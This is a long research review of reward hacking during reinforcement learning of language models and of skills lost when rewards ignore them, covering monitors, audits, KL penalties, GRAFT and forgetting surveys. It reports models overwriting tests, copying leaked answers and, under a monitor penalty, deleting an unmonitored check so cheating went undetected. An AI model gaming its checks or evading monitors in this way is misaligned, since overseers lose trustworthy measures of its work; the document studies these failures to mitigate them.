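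Often the developer doesn't know every flaw. A common fallback is to use a second program or model, called a monitor, to flag suspicious rollouts so that training can penalise them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares such methods on Qwen3-4B in two settings: a coding task whose tests the model can overwrite, and medical conversations where training partly rewards sycophancy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third setting, writing biographies.

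In a longer write-up of the coding experiment, models trained without intervention cheated in about 79% of their responses. Penalties based on a perfect monitor kept cheating near zero. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one run still learned to cheat, which brought the average to 15%. Excluding flagged rollouts from the updates, instead of penalising them, harmed the model's coding slightly less, but more of those runs ended in cheating.

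Penalties can also push a model towards shortcuts that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' version of Countdown with a monitor that caught only tests rewritten to pass automatically. With a penalty, the model stopped rewriting tests that way. In about 26% of rollouts it instead deleted the check that it had used each number exactly once, and the monitor detected no cheating.

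### Why the checker's own record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that a method relying only on a flawed checker's feedback cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. For example, a checker might accept both the correct answer, 19, and the wrong answer, 43, for 25 − 12 + 6. The training record contains the prompt, the responses, their rewards and anything computed from these, such as gradients.

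As in the proof about monitors, the record would look the same whether 19 were the correct answer and 43 the error, or the reverse. A method that uses only the record would therefore make the same update in both cases. To keep its guarantee, that update would have to make the wrong answer less likely without making the correct one less likely, and no single update can do that in both cases. Neither longer records nor added randomness helps.

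The proof shows that no method can be guaranteed to work regardless of what the right answers are. A method may still work on a particular task. Outside knowledge removes the difficulty, and for sums a calculator is enough to supply the right answers.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues add that outside knowledge through audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, estimated from the audits. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of h from each update. But correct and incorrect responses share weights, so this can also suppress correct ones. Projected audit correction first removes the part of h that lies along g:

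v = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) · g

It then subtracts a multiple of v. Since v is at right angles to g, a small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Any accepted errors it removes must therefore become correct responses. In a network with two weights, g = (3, 0) and h = (1, 1), the two corrections would have these effects per unit of step size:

| Correction | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
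|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract h = (1, 1) | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Subtract v = (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Moya and colleagues tried both corrections on their digit-replacement task, in which the checker tested only the last two digits. They audited either every accepted response or a random quarter of them. These are the averages over five seeds after 20 rounds:

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
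|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting h | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting v | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, subtracting h | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, subtracting v | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run with the projected correction, compared with about 293 for auditing them all. The projection made no clear difference to the final result, but training reached that result sooner with it. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of problems after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

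The correction has to outweigh the pressure from the reward, and the theory requires audits to keep exposing the model's errors as it changes. In the experiment, every audit label was correct and any accepted response could be audited. A type of error that auditors never examine or recognise could still spread.

Because the test prompts kept the hint, the high scores are strong evidence that the correction prevents the shortcut. But Moya and colleagues did not test the model without the hint or check whether its other skills had changed. A developer who can audit plain sums automatically could use the same program as the checker. Audits are more useful where checking every answer properly would be too expensive.

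### The price of moving away from the original model

A KL penalty requires no knowledge of the shortcut. Training maximises

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where J(π) is the mean proxy reward and β sets the price of moving away from the original model, π₀. Suppose the original model copies in 5% of its responses and calculates in the rest, with 80% success, and that training can change only how often it copies. Copying then earns 0.2 more than calculating, and the best copying share s satisfies

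s / (1 − s) = (0.05 / 0.95) · exp(0.2 / β)

| β | Copying share | Mean reward | Divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.825 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.856 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 0.948 | 1.66 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0.003 |

Without training, the mean reward would be 0.81. Every penalty in the table allows some extra copying, and the weakest lets copying take over completely while subtracting 0.003 from the reward. The deduction is only slightly larger when the shortcut starts out rare. If the original model copied once in a million responses, always copying would have a divergence of 13.8 and, at β = 0.001, a penalty of 0.014.

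This fits the results of Deng, Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on leaked answers and used a KL penalty with β = 0.001 in all their runs. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still had zero accuracy when tested without the leak. A much larger β might have helped, but it would also have more heavily penalized improvement that didn't rely on the leak.

Moya and colleagues show that the penalty guarantees little. If training starts from the original model and follows the exact gradient, the divergence is at most the gain in acceptance divided by β, and the share of accepted errors changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. With a starting acceptance of 0.81 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 1.9, so the bound still allows the share of accepted errors to rise by up to 97 percentage points.

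Because the penalty covers only the training prompts, it may also fail to protect arithmetic elsewhere. If every prompt displays a total, changes in how the model answers plain sums don't increase the penalty. The penalty also averages over the trained model's own responses, so once only one in a thousand contains a calculation, an update could ruin the addition steps while barely affecting the penalty. Also measuring the divergence on worked solutions to plain sums would address both problems.

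*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* moves the penalty from the response to the prompt. A language model assigns probabilities to the prompt's tokens as it reads them, and prompt KL regularization penalises changes in those probabilities. In three tasks, it kept the shortcut rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and true accuracy was as good or better. The paper proposes that a model has to represent the task differently before it learns to exploit the reward. Transplanting prompt activations from one model to another could transfer or reduce the exploit, which supports this explanation. Like the ordinary penalty, prompt KL regularization applies only to the prompts used in training.

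### Restricting the direction of the updates

A KL penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes, whereas trusted-direction projection limits which way the weights can move. Deng, Huang and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean worked solutions. For each weight matrix, they found the K main output directions of the resulting change, which form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning they replaced each gradient G with

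G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the directions that changed most in the clean training. If the only trusted direction is (1, 0) and the gradient gives a change of (0.2, 3), the update becomes (0.2, 0). This prevents the model from learning a shortcut that depends on the second component, but it would still allow one that lies along the trusted direction.

Without the restriction to trusted directions, the proxy reward reached its plateau near 0.9 in about 50 steps. With one trusted direction per matrix, it did not reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten, the model did not use the shortcut for about 200 steps. The model also learned more with more directions. Its accuracy without the leaked answers peaked at 0.541 with ten directions, compared with 0.522 with one, but the ten-direction accuracy had fallen to 0.510 after two passes through the data.

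Deng, Huang and colleagues also tried gradient regularization, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose performance changes little when they are altered slightly. Both methods only postponed the collapse. Accuracy was 0.39 and 0.44 respectively after one pass, and zero for both after two.

All these accuracies come from problems without the leaked answers, so they show that the projection preserved the skill during the experiment. The projection also delayed the shortcut, so longer training could still end in collapse. The clean solutions also have to cover the skill, because directions learned from algebra might block an update that would have improved long addition.

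### Putting the shortcut in removable weights

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, lets the model learn the shortcut but tries to keep it in a part of the network that they can delete. They freeze the original weights and add two sets of neurons, which they call the retain and forget adapters, to every MLP. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model produces rollouts with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags those that take a shortcut it recognises.
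2. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. All other rollouts update both adapters.
3. The model also practises a separate task that has no known loophole, with only the retain adapter switched on and updated.

After training, they delete the forget adapter. The monitor never changes a rollout's reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection.

GRAFT also calculates advantages differently. Suppose a group contains two flagged shortcuts and a correct calculation, each with a reward of 1, and a failed calculation with a reward of 0. The group's average reward is 0.75, which would give the two calculations advantages of +0.25 and −0.75, so the retain adapter's training signal would be mostly negative. GRAFT instead uses the average of the unflagged rollouts, 0.5, which makes the advantages +0.5 and −0.5 before scaling.

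In the Countdown experiment, the model with both adapters cheated in up to 38% of rollouts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model without the forget adapter solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model did. These are averages over eight seeds. When the team trained the model with no intervention, its performance on the same puzzles collapsed in two of three seeds.

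They also trained both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one. That model solved the puzzles equally well but still cheated in about 22% of rollouts. Sending the flagged updates to a separate adapter therefore seems to have prevented the shortcut but not improved the arithmetic.

The monitor caught only one kind of cheating, yet the other kinds did not spread. One explanation from Ward and colleagues is that a model already earning the full reward through the detected shortcut would gain little from an undetected one. Geodesic's result for equally rewarded strategies is consistent with this explanation.

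GRAFT fails if the model takes the shortcut in every rollout, because there are then no honest solutions to train the retain adapter. Some useful skill may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. Practice on the separate task made little difference in Countdown, but performance fell almost to zero in two of six toy tasks when the equivalent step was left out. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the experiments are limited to small models and simple monitors.

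Because the original weights stay frozen, deleting both adapters would restore the original model with its arithmetic unchanged. This works for any adapter on a frozen model, but it also removes everything the model learned during reinforcement learning.

### Practising without the shortcut

Another way to preserve the skill is to keep exercising it. Ward and colleagues repeated their Countdown experiment with a loophole in only half the prompts. The other half included a statement that the test file was read-only, and the reward ignored any changes to the file. On clean puzzles, every method now performed about equally well, because even a model that cheated at every opportunity had to solve the other half.

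This is the clearest case of preserving the model's arithmetic skill without preventing the shortcut. The Stanford students relied on the same idea when they gradually withdrew the calculator.

The result depends on whether the model can tell the two kinds of problem apart. If it can, it may learn to cheat on one and calculate on the other. If it can't, it has to choose a single strategy. Let m be the share of problems without the shortcut. Always taking the shortcut then earns 1 − m on average, and calculating earns c, its success rate. Calculation pays better when

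m > 1 − c

A model that gets 80% of its sums right would need more than 20% of the problems to be free of the shortcut, and one that gets 30% right would need more than 70%. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, sorting numbers, a very small model did not distinguish the prompts that rewarded the shortcut from the half that did not. It attempted the shortcut on both and never learned to sort.

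The copying model could easily recognise plain sums because they display no total. Mixing them into training would probably preserve its ability to add them but leave it copying wherever a total appeared. The developer could discourage the copying as well by displaying totals in some problems and scoring those with a correct checker.

Replaying pretraining data would work differently. Each update would include some text from pretraining, such as worked sums, and train the model to predict it:

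total objective = J(π) + μ · (average log probability of the replayed text)

The weight μ determines how strongly this term counteracts the shortcut. The term reinforces calculation even if the model no longer produces any, which a reward can't do. The replayed text also can't fill up with copies, as a store of successful rollouts can. But a model can predict worked solutions without writing them when it answers a problem, so it might keep the steps of addition and go on copying. It is not yet known how well this works while training rewards a shortcut.

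Developers can also stop training early and retrain on honest solutions. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, did this with the leaked-answer problems, starting from a checkpoint at step 10. They sampled responses, kept those with correct answers, and used GRIFT to remove the ones that had probably relied on the leak. GRIFT computes the gradient that would make each response more likely, compresses it into a short list of numbers, and groups the lists into two clusters. In the experiment, a strong language model then inspected 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the honest solutions.

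| Training | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full run with leaked answers | 5.7% |
| Stopped at step 10 | 30.5% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection of correct answers | 32.0% |
| Then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% |
| Training without leaked answers | 48.4% |

Most of the improvement over the full run came from stopping early. GRIFT also became less reliable once shortcuts made up more than 90% of the responses. A problem counted as solved in these scores only if the model answered it correctly both with a correct hint and with an incorrect one. A model that could solve the problem without a hint but copied the incorrect one would fail, so the scores measure how well a model resists the shortcut more than how well it retains the skill.

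### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Test without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising flagged rollouts | A monitor that catches nearly every shortcut | Yes, on Countdown puzzles |
| Projected audit correction | Reliable labels for some accepted answers | No, the hint stayed in the prompt |
| KL penalty | The original model and a suitable β | Yes, and accuracy fell to zero with β = 0.001 |
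| Trusted-direction projection | Clean worked solutions | Yes, and accuracy stayed above 0.5 |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some shortcuts, and often a task without a loophole | Yes, and the model improved by about 16 points |
| Mixed problems | Problems known to lack the shortcut | Yes, with similar scores for every method |
| Early stopping and GRIFT | An early checkpoint and a few inspected responses | No, the test prompts contained hints |

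Even the tests without the shortcut used the kind of problem that the model had practised. A Countdown score can rise because the model gets better at searching for combinations, even if its addition gets slightly worse. To show that a method preserves arithmetic in general, researchers would also need to test the model on new calculations, including some with operations that the training problems did not use.

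## Whether models lose competence that the reward ignores

A model that learns to copy instead of doing arithmetic is one case of a wider concern. A reward measures only some of what a developer wants from a model. If all of a model's skills depend on the same weights and training time, rewarding some may weaken the others.

### Paying for part of the job

Economists met this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect what the tests leave out. If the tests measure basic skills exactly, the best rate of pay for improving them is

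α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the tested and untested skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs, is how much effort the teacher withdraws from the untested skills for each extra unit spent on the tested ones. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the teacher withdraws half a unit, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If the teacher withdraws a whole unit, the best rate is zero, and a fixed wage beats any bonus. If work on the tested skills makes the others easier to teach, the ratio is negative, and at −0.5 the best rate rises to 1.5.

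In training, the counterpart of this ratio is how much an unrewarded skill changes for each unit of improvement in a rewarded one, although a language model has no effort to withhold. The dot product in the interference formula determines whether that change is a gain or a loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system whose objective includes only some of the attributes its designer cares about. They assume limited resources, so no attribute can rise indefinitely without others falling, and prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, so optimisation would not have converged.

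Their example is a recommender system with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. With only two skills, a rewarded one a and an unrewarded one b, the limit is

a² + b² ≤ 100

Suppose the developer values the skills equally, neither can fall below zero, and the model starts with a = 6 and b = 8.

| Rewarded skill | Unrewarded skill | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
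| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The total rises slightly before it falls, so an early check would not show a problem. The harm depends on how far the unrewarded skill can drop. If that skill could not fall below 6, the total would never go below its starting value.

### Do skills compete?

The example starts at the resource limit, but a pretrained network may be far from its limit. A model that starts with a = 3 and b = 4 could raise the rewarded skill to about 9.2 without losing any of the other skill. Only raising it further, from 9.2 to 10, would require reducing the other skill, and a run that stopped earlier would avoid that loss.

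A network can forget an old skill even when it has enough capacity for both the old and the new, as McCloskey and Cohen's did. In that case, replaying old training examples can preserve the old skill without making the new one worse.

The resource limit also leaves out the possibility that improving one skill improves another. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and four invented algebraic systems, including the addition of whole numbers written in a base-7 cipher. They rewarded the models only for single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five.

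Raising a model's chance of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.7 raises its chance of completing a five-step chain from 0.2% to 17%. After training, models succeeded in at least one attempt in eight on 22.6% of the chains that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts. Training had rewarded the steps that made up these chains, but never the chains themselves.

Arithmetic can benefit in the same way from a reward for solving word problems. If the model has to add to reach the answer, rewarding the answer also reinforces the addition. A shortcut lets the model get the reward without adding. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, calculating then goes from supporting the rewarded task to competing with the shortcut.

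In the same experiment, the Llama and Gemma models also became noticeably worse at some operations they had mastered before training, while the Qwen models lost little. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the training objective. It averages the reward over all problems, so large gains on weak operations can outweigh losses on strong ones. An operation with near-perfect accuracy also has more room to fall than to rise, but this is true of Qwen too, so it doesn't explain why the families differ. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less because its responses were more logically consistent to begin with, which is plausible but untested.

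Training rewarded the kind of operation that got worse, so this is evidence that reinforcement learning can improve one rewarded skill while weakening another. It is only indirect evidence about skills that the reward ignores.

### A vision model that lost one skill

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, looked at unrewarded skills directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on visual reasoning problems. They compared this with versions that mixed in general data, such as locating objects and reading text in images. One version gave every training objective equal weight. Another, called RECAP, adjusted the weights during training. These are five of the nine benchmarks:

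| Benchmark | Before | Reasoning only | Replay, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the described part of an image (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| General image questions (MMBench) | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| Visual maths (MathVerse) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

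Training on reasoning alone lowered the model's score by 7.6 points on LISA and by about one point on reading text. It raised the scores on the other seven benchmarks, including some that need little reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's ratio evidently has different signs for different skills in the same model.

Replay prevented the loss on LISA even with equal weights. RECAP gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or fluctuating, but late in training its formula would give the fluctuating accuracy reward only about 6% more weight than a format reward that had levelled off. The replayed data was probably the main reason the skill was preserved. Phan and colleagues did not try to restore the skill after it declined, so it could have been lost or merely unused.

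The comparison of published reasoning models is harder to interpret. One model, Vision-R1-7B, scored exactly zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the scorer was probably rejecting the format of the model's answers. The same problem can exaggerate gains. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored only 6% on ScienceQA, another multiple-choice test, and training raised this to about 60% or more. Much of that gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

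A model rewarded only for its final answers can also keep getting them right while its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to how it reached them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking how the predicted answer changes. After training with verifiable rewards, this dependence declined on 19 of 40 tasks.

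### Answers in the wrong language

The largest recent losses come from a multilingual model. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indian languages. The training tasks were maths, structured outputs such as JSON, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions. No part of the reward depended on the language of the answer.

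On XQuAD, a test of extracting short answers from a passage, the model's F1 score rose by 11.7 points in English and fell by 19.3 in the Indian languages. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. On the Indian-language version, the proportion of answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An English answer has almost no words in common with a Hindi reference, so it would score close to zero even if it were correct. Translating the answers before scoring them would show how much of the reading skill remained.

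When the rollouts for a prompt included both Latin and Indian scripts, answers in the Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of this gap came from structured outputs and workplace tasks, where a response made up of English field names can earn full marks. The gap may partly reflect other differences between the answers, and it shrank to 0.066 when Raj and colleagues included very short answers. Still, training probably put some pressure on the model to stop using Indian scripts, although nobody had designed the reward to do this.

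A separate run from the same starting point added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages and a reward for using the right script. The resulting model scored an F1 of 50.4 on the Indian-language extraction test. Its score collapsed after 20 steps of training with another language model as the judge. Distilling for 20 more steps from the model's earlier version restored most of the lost score.

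| Stage | Exact match | Exact-match rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the judge | 32.00 | Strict | 50.44 |
| After the judge | 1.91 | Lenient | 17.67 |
| After distillation | 33.52 | Lenient | 47.13 |

The exact-match scores are not fully comparable, because the grader changed in late August 2026. The old rule required the answer to be identical to the reference, and the new one also accepts a longer answer that contains it. The change can't have caused the collapse, since a more lenient rule would raise the later score. But for the same reason, 33.52 can't be read as an improvement on 32.00. The F1 calculation did not change, and by that measure distillation recovered about 90% of the loss.

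Training with the judge made answers much longer, which by itself lowers F1. A thirty-word response that contains the correct three-word answer has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of only 0.18. The lenient rule would still have counted that response as a match, but it matched fewer than 2% of responses, so the model had mostly stopped reproducing the reference wording, perhaps because it paraphrased or switched languages.

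The judge read whole answers, so it could have penalised this. Raj and colleagues suggest that it may have preferred fuller explanations to short extracts, but they did not measure its preferences. In the same run, the model's scores on two tests of following instructions in Indian languages changed little compared with the collapse in extraction. One rose from 60.0 to 64.0, and the other fell from 63.3 to 59.1.

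The quick recovery suggests that much of the extraction skill remained. It is weaker evidence than savings would be, because the earlier model supplied the right probabilities at every token and there was no first-time learner for comparison. The whole sequence also comes from one run and one benchmark.

### Solving fewer kinds of problem

A model can also improve on average while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. In one of Yue and colleagues' maths runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. On the Minerva maths benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem. After training, there were more problems that the model solved with high accuracy,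 but also more that it never solved.

The pattern can appear with just two problems. Suppose a model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 5%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 0.175 to 0.45, but pass@128 falls from almost 1 to 0.5. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute Yue and colleagues' result to this kind of polarisation.

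The loss of variety in responses explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its responses were as varied as the original's, it did somewhat better but still solved fewer problems at high k. Adding a small KL penalty, which keeps the trained model closer to the original on average, did not preserve the original's rare solutions; it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

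Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without creating new ones. Two later papers disagree. Wang, Li and colleagues count the newly solvable chains as new abilities, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond that of the original model.

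Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each step of a five-step chain right, it will get the whole chain right about once in 400 attempts. It will usually fail all of 128 attempts, even though it can in principle already solve the problem. Whether training has created an ability or made a very rare one usable depends on how often a model must succeed to count as having the ability.

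The results are compatible. Training on a broad set of maths problems can concentrate probability on those the model already solves fairly often, and training on single steps can let it solve longer problems that use those steps. For arithmetic, this suggests that practising short sums whose answers are properly checked could help with long ones, while rewarding the model on a fixed mixture of sums might make it worse at the hardest ones.

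### How much ordinary training forgets

Researchers worried about such losses before there were reasoning models. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI tried to limit them in InstructGPT, a 2022 model that learned from human preferences, by mixing pretraining text into its reinforcement learning. The loss became known as the alignment tax. In 2024, Lin and colleagues reported that averaging the weights of different models reduced it. Those models and rewards differ a good deal from current ones, so the size of the tax then is weak evidence of its size now.

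Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, provide the broadest recent survey. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. For each question, they checked whether a right answer had become wrong or a wrong one right. A lucky guess can look like knowledge that the model later forgot, so they subtracted the forgetting that guessing alone would produce. For questions with k options, and accuracies a before training and a′ after it, this is

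chance forgetting = (1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test rises from 70% to 75% because 15% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 10% changed from right to wrong. Guessing would account for 2.5 points of each change, so the model would have gained 12.5% of the answers and forgotten 7.5%. The average would show only the five-point gain.

By this measure, Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting than research on continual learning would suggest. Models in that research usually learn one narrow task after another. Reasoning training that started from a base model (one without instruction tuning) generally caused little forgetting and brought large gains in maths and logic. The main exceptions were moderate losses in general knowledge and losses above 20% on questions about culture. Larger models tended to forget less. Averaging the weights of two models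 did not reliably help, unlike in the earlier work on the alignment tax.

Models trained on narrow data did worse. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on competitive programming, showed a great deal of forgetting in every category, as did Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Harmon and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the errors were failures to follow instructions. Some models gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, and others put the answer inside Python code. The scores therefore probably overstate the loss of knowledge.

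The survey has limits as evidence about reinforcement learning. It groups reinforcement learning with supervised training on reasoning, because the two showed similar patterns. It also compares finished models whose training data differed in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

The multilingual model is a more direct example. Its extraction in Indian languages collapsed while most of its scores rose. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 85.8% to 94.3% in English, and from 79.6% to 84.6% on a similar test in Indian languages. Its scores in science, general knowledge and translation also improved.

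Some of these gains have the same weakness as the losses. The model's score on the MATH benchmark rose by about 35 points, but 95% of that came from putting its final answer in the required box more often. Accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. If the answers it left unboxed before training were often right, its maths improved only a little.

### Ignored, penalised or replaced

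These findings are easier to reconcile once one asks what the reward does to each skill.

| Effect of the reward | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the skill | Marking parts of an image, knowledge of culture | Many models, with mostly small changes and a few large losses |
| It favours responses that don't use the skill | Answering in an Indian script | A large fall in one multilingual model |
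| It pays for the skill until a shortcut pays better | Adding when the prompt displays a total | Complete collapse, in small models on narrow tasks |
| It pays for the skill only as part of an average | Mastered algebra operations, rarely solved maths problems | Losses on some problems while the average rises |

A skill that the reward ignores changes only through side effects of other updates, which may help or harm it. The general argument implies that such skills end at their minimum, but real training runs usually stop well before that, and many skills improve along with the rewarded ones. *RL's Razor* reports that scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, which is consistent with this.

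If the reward penalises a skill, training pushes against that skill at every update in which the model still uses it. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a reward will penalise a skill or just ignore it. For example, the format-only reward ignored the answer but may have penalised the working behind it.

A shortcut puts a skill under the same pressure, even though the developer meant to reward that skill. The loss is harder to notice because the score meant to measure the skill keeps rising. The survey of ordinary training doesn't rule out this loss, since a model can keep its general knowledge while it stops adding numbers. The copying experiment also isn't evidence that a model would forget history or geography.

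### Choosing what to test

The most informative evaluations are close to the rewarded task but differ from it, or from each other, in one respect. The two versions of XQuAD exposed the multilingual model's problem clearly because they differ in language but share a scoring rule. Averaging their scores would have shown a fall of less than four points. For arithmetic, the equivalent is to test the same sums with and without a displayed total.

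Averages over many skills can hide large losses in some of them. When Cui, Yang and colleagues retrained a model on one problem, it lost most of its success on related problems, but its average on the full test set fell only from 80.2 to 78.5. Counting the questions that go from right to wrong exposes such losses. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) uses the share of correct rollouts for each prompt, which also captures partial losses, such as a fall from eight correct rollouts out of eight to five.

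Along with scores, researchers should report the form of the answers, including their length, their language and how often they follow the required format. In the multilingual model, these details changed the interpretation of both the largest gain and the largest loss. Researchers also have to keep the same grading rule throughout, or regrade the old responses if it changes.

The skills worth tracking can also change during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who can reward only some attributes should choose those that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and revise the choice as the system changes. In the two-skill example, the designer should always reward the weaker skill. Their guarantee holds only if the designer revises the choice often and the system never lowers one attribute except to raise another.

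Adding a neglected skill to the reward can weaken other skills. Under the strict rule, the multilingual model's exact-match score on extraction was 32.0 with the additional tasks and rewards for Indian languages and 12.9 without them. But the version with them scored about 13 points lower on a coding benchmark and 14 lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The two versions differed in several other ways, so the new rewards may not explain all of these drops. Developers would have missed the drops if they had tested only the skills they set out to repair.
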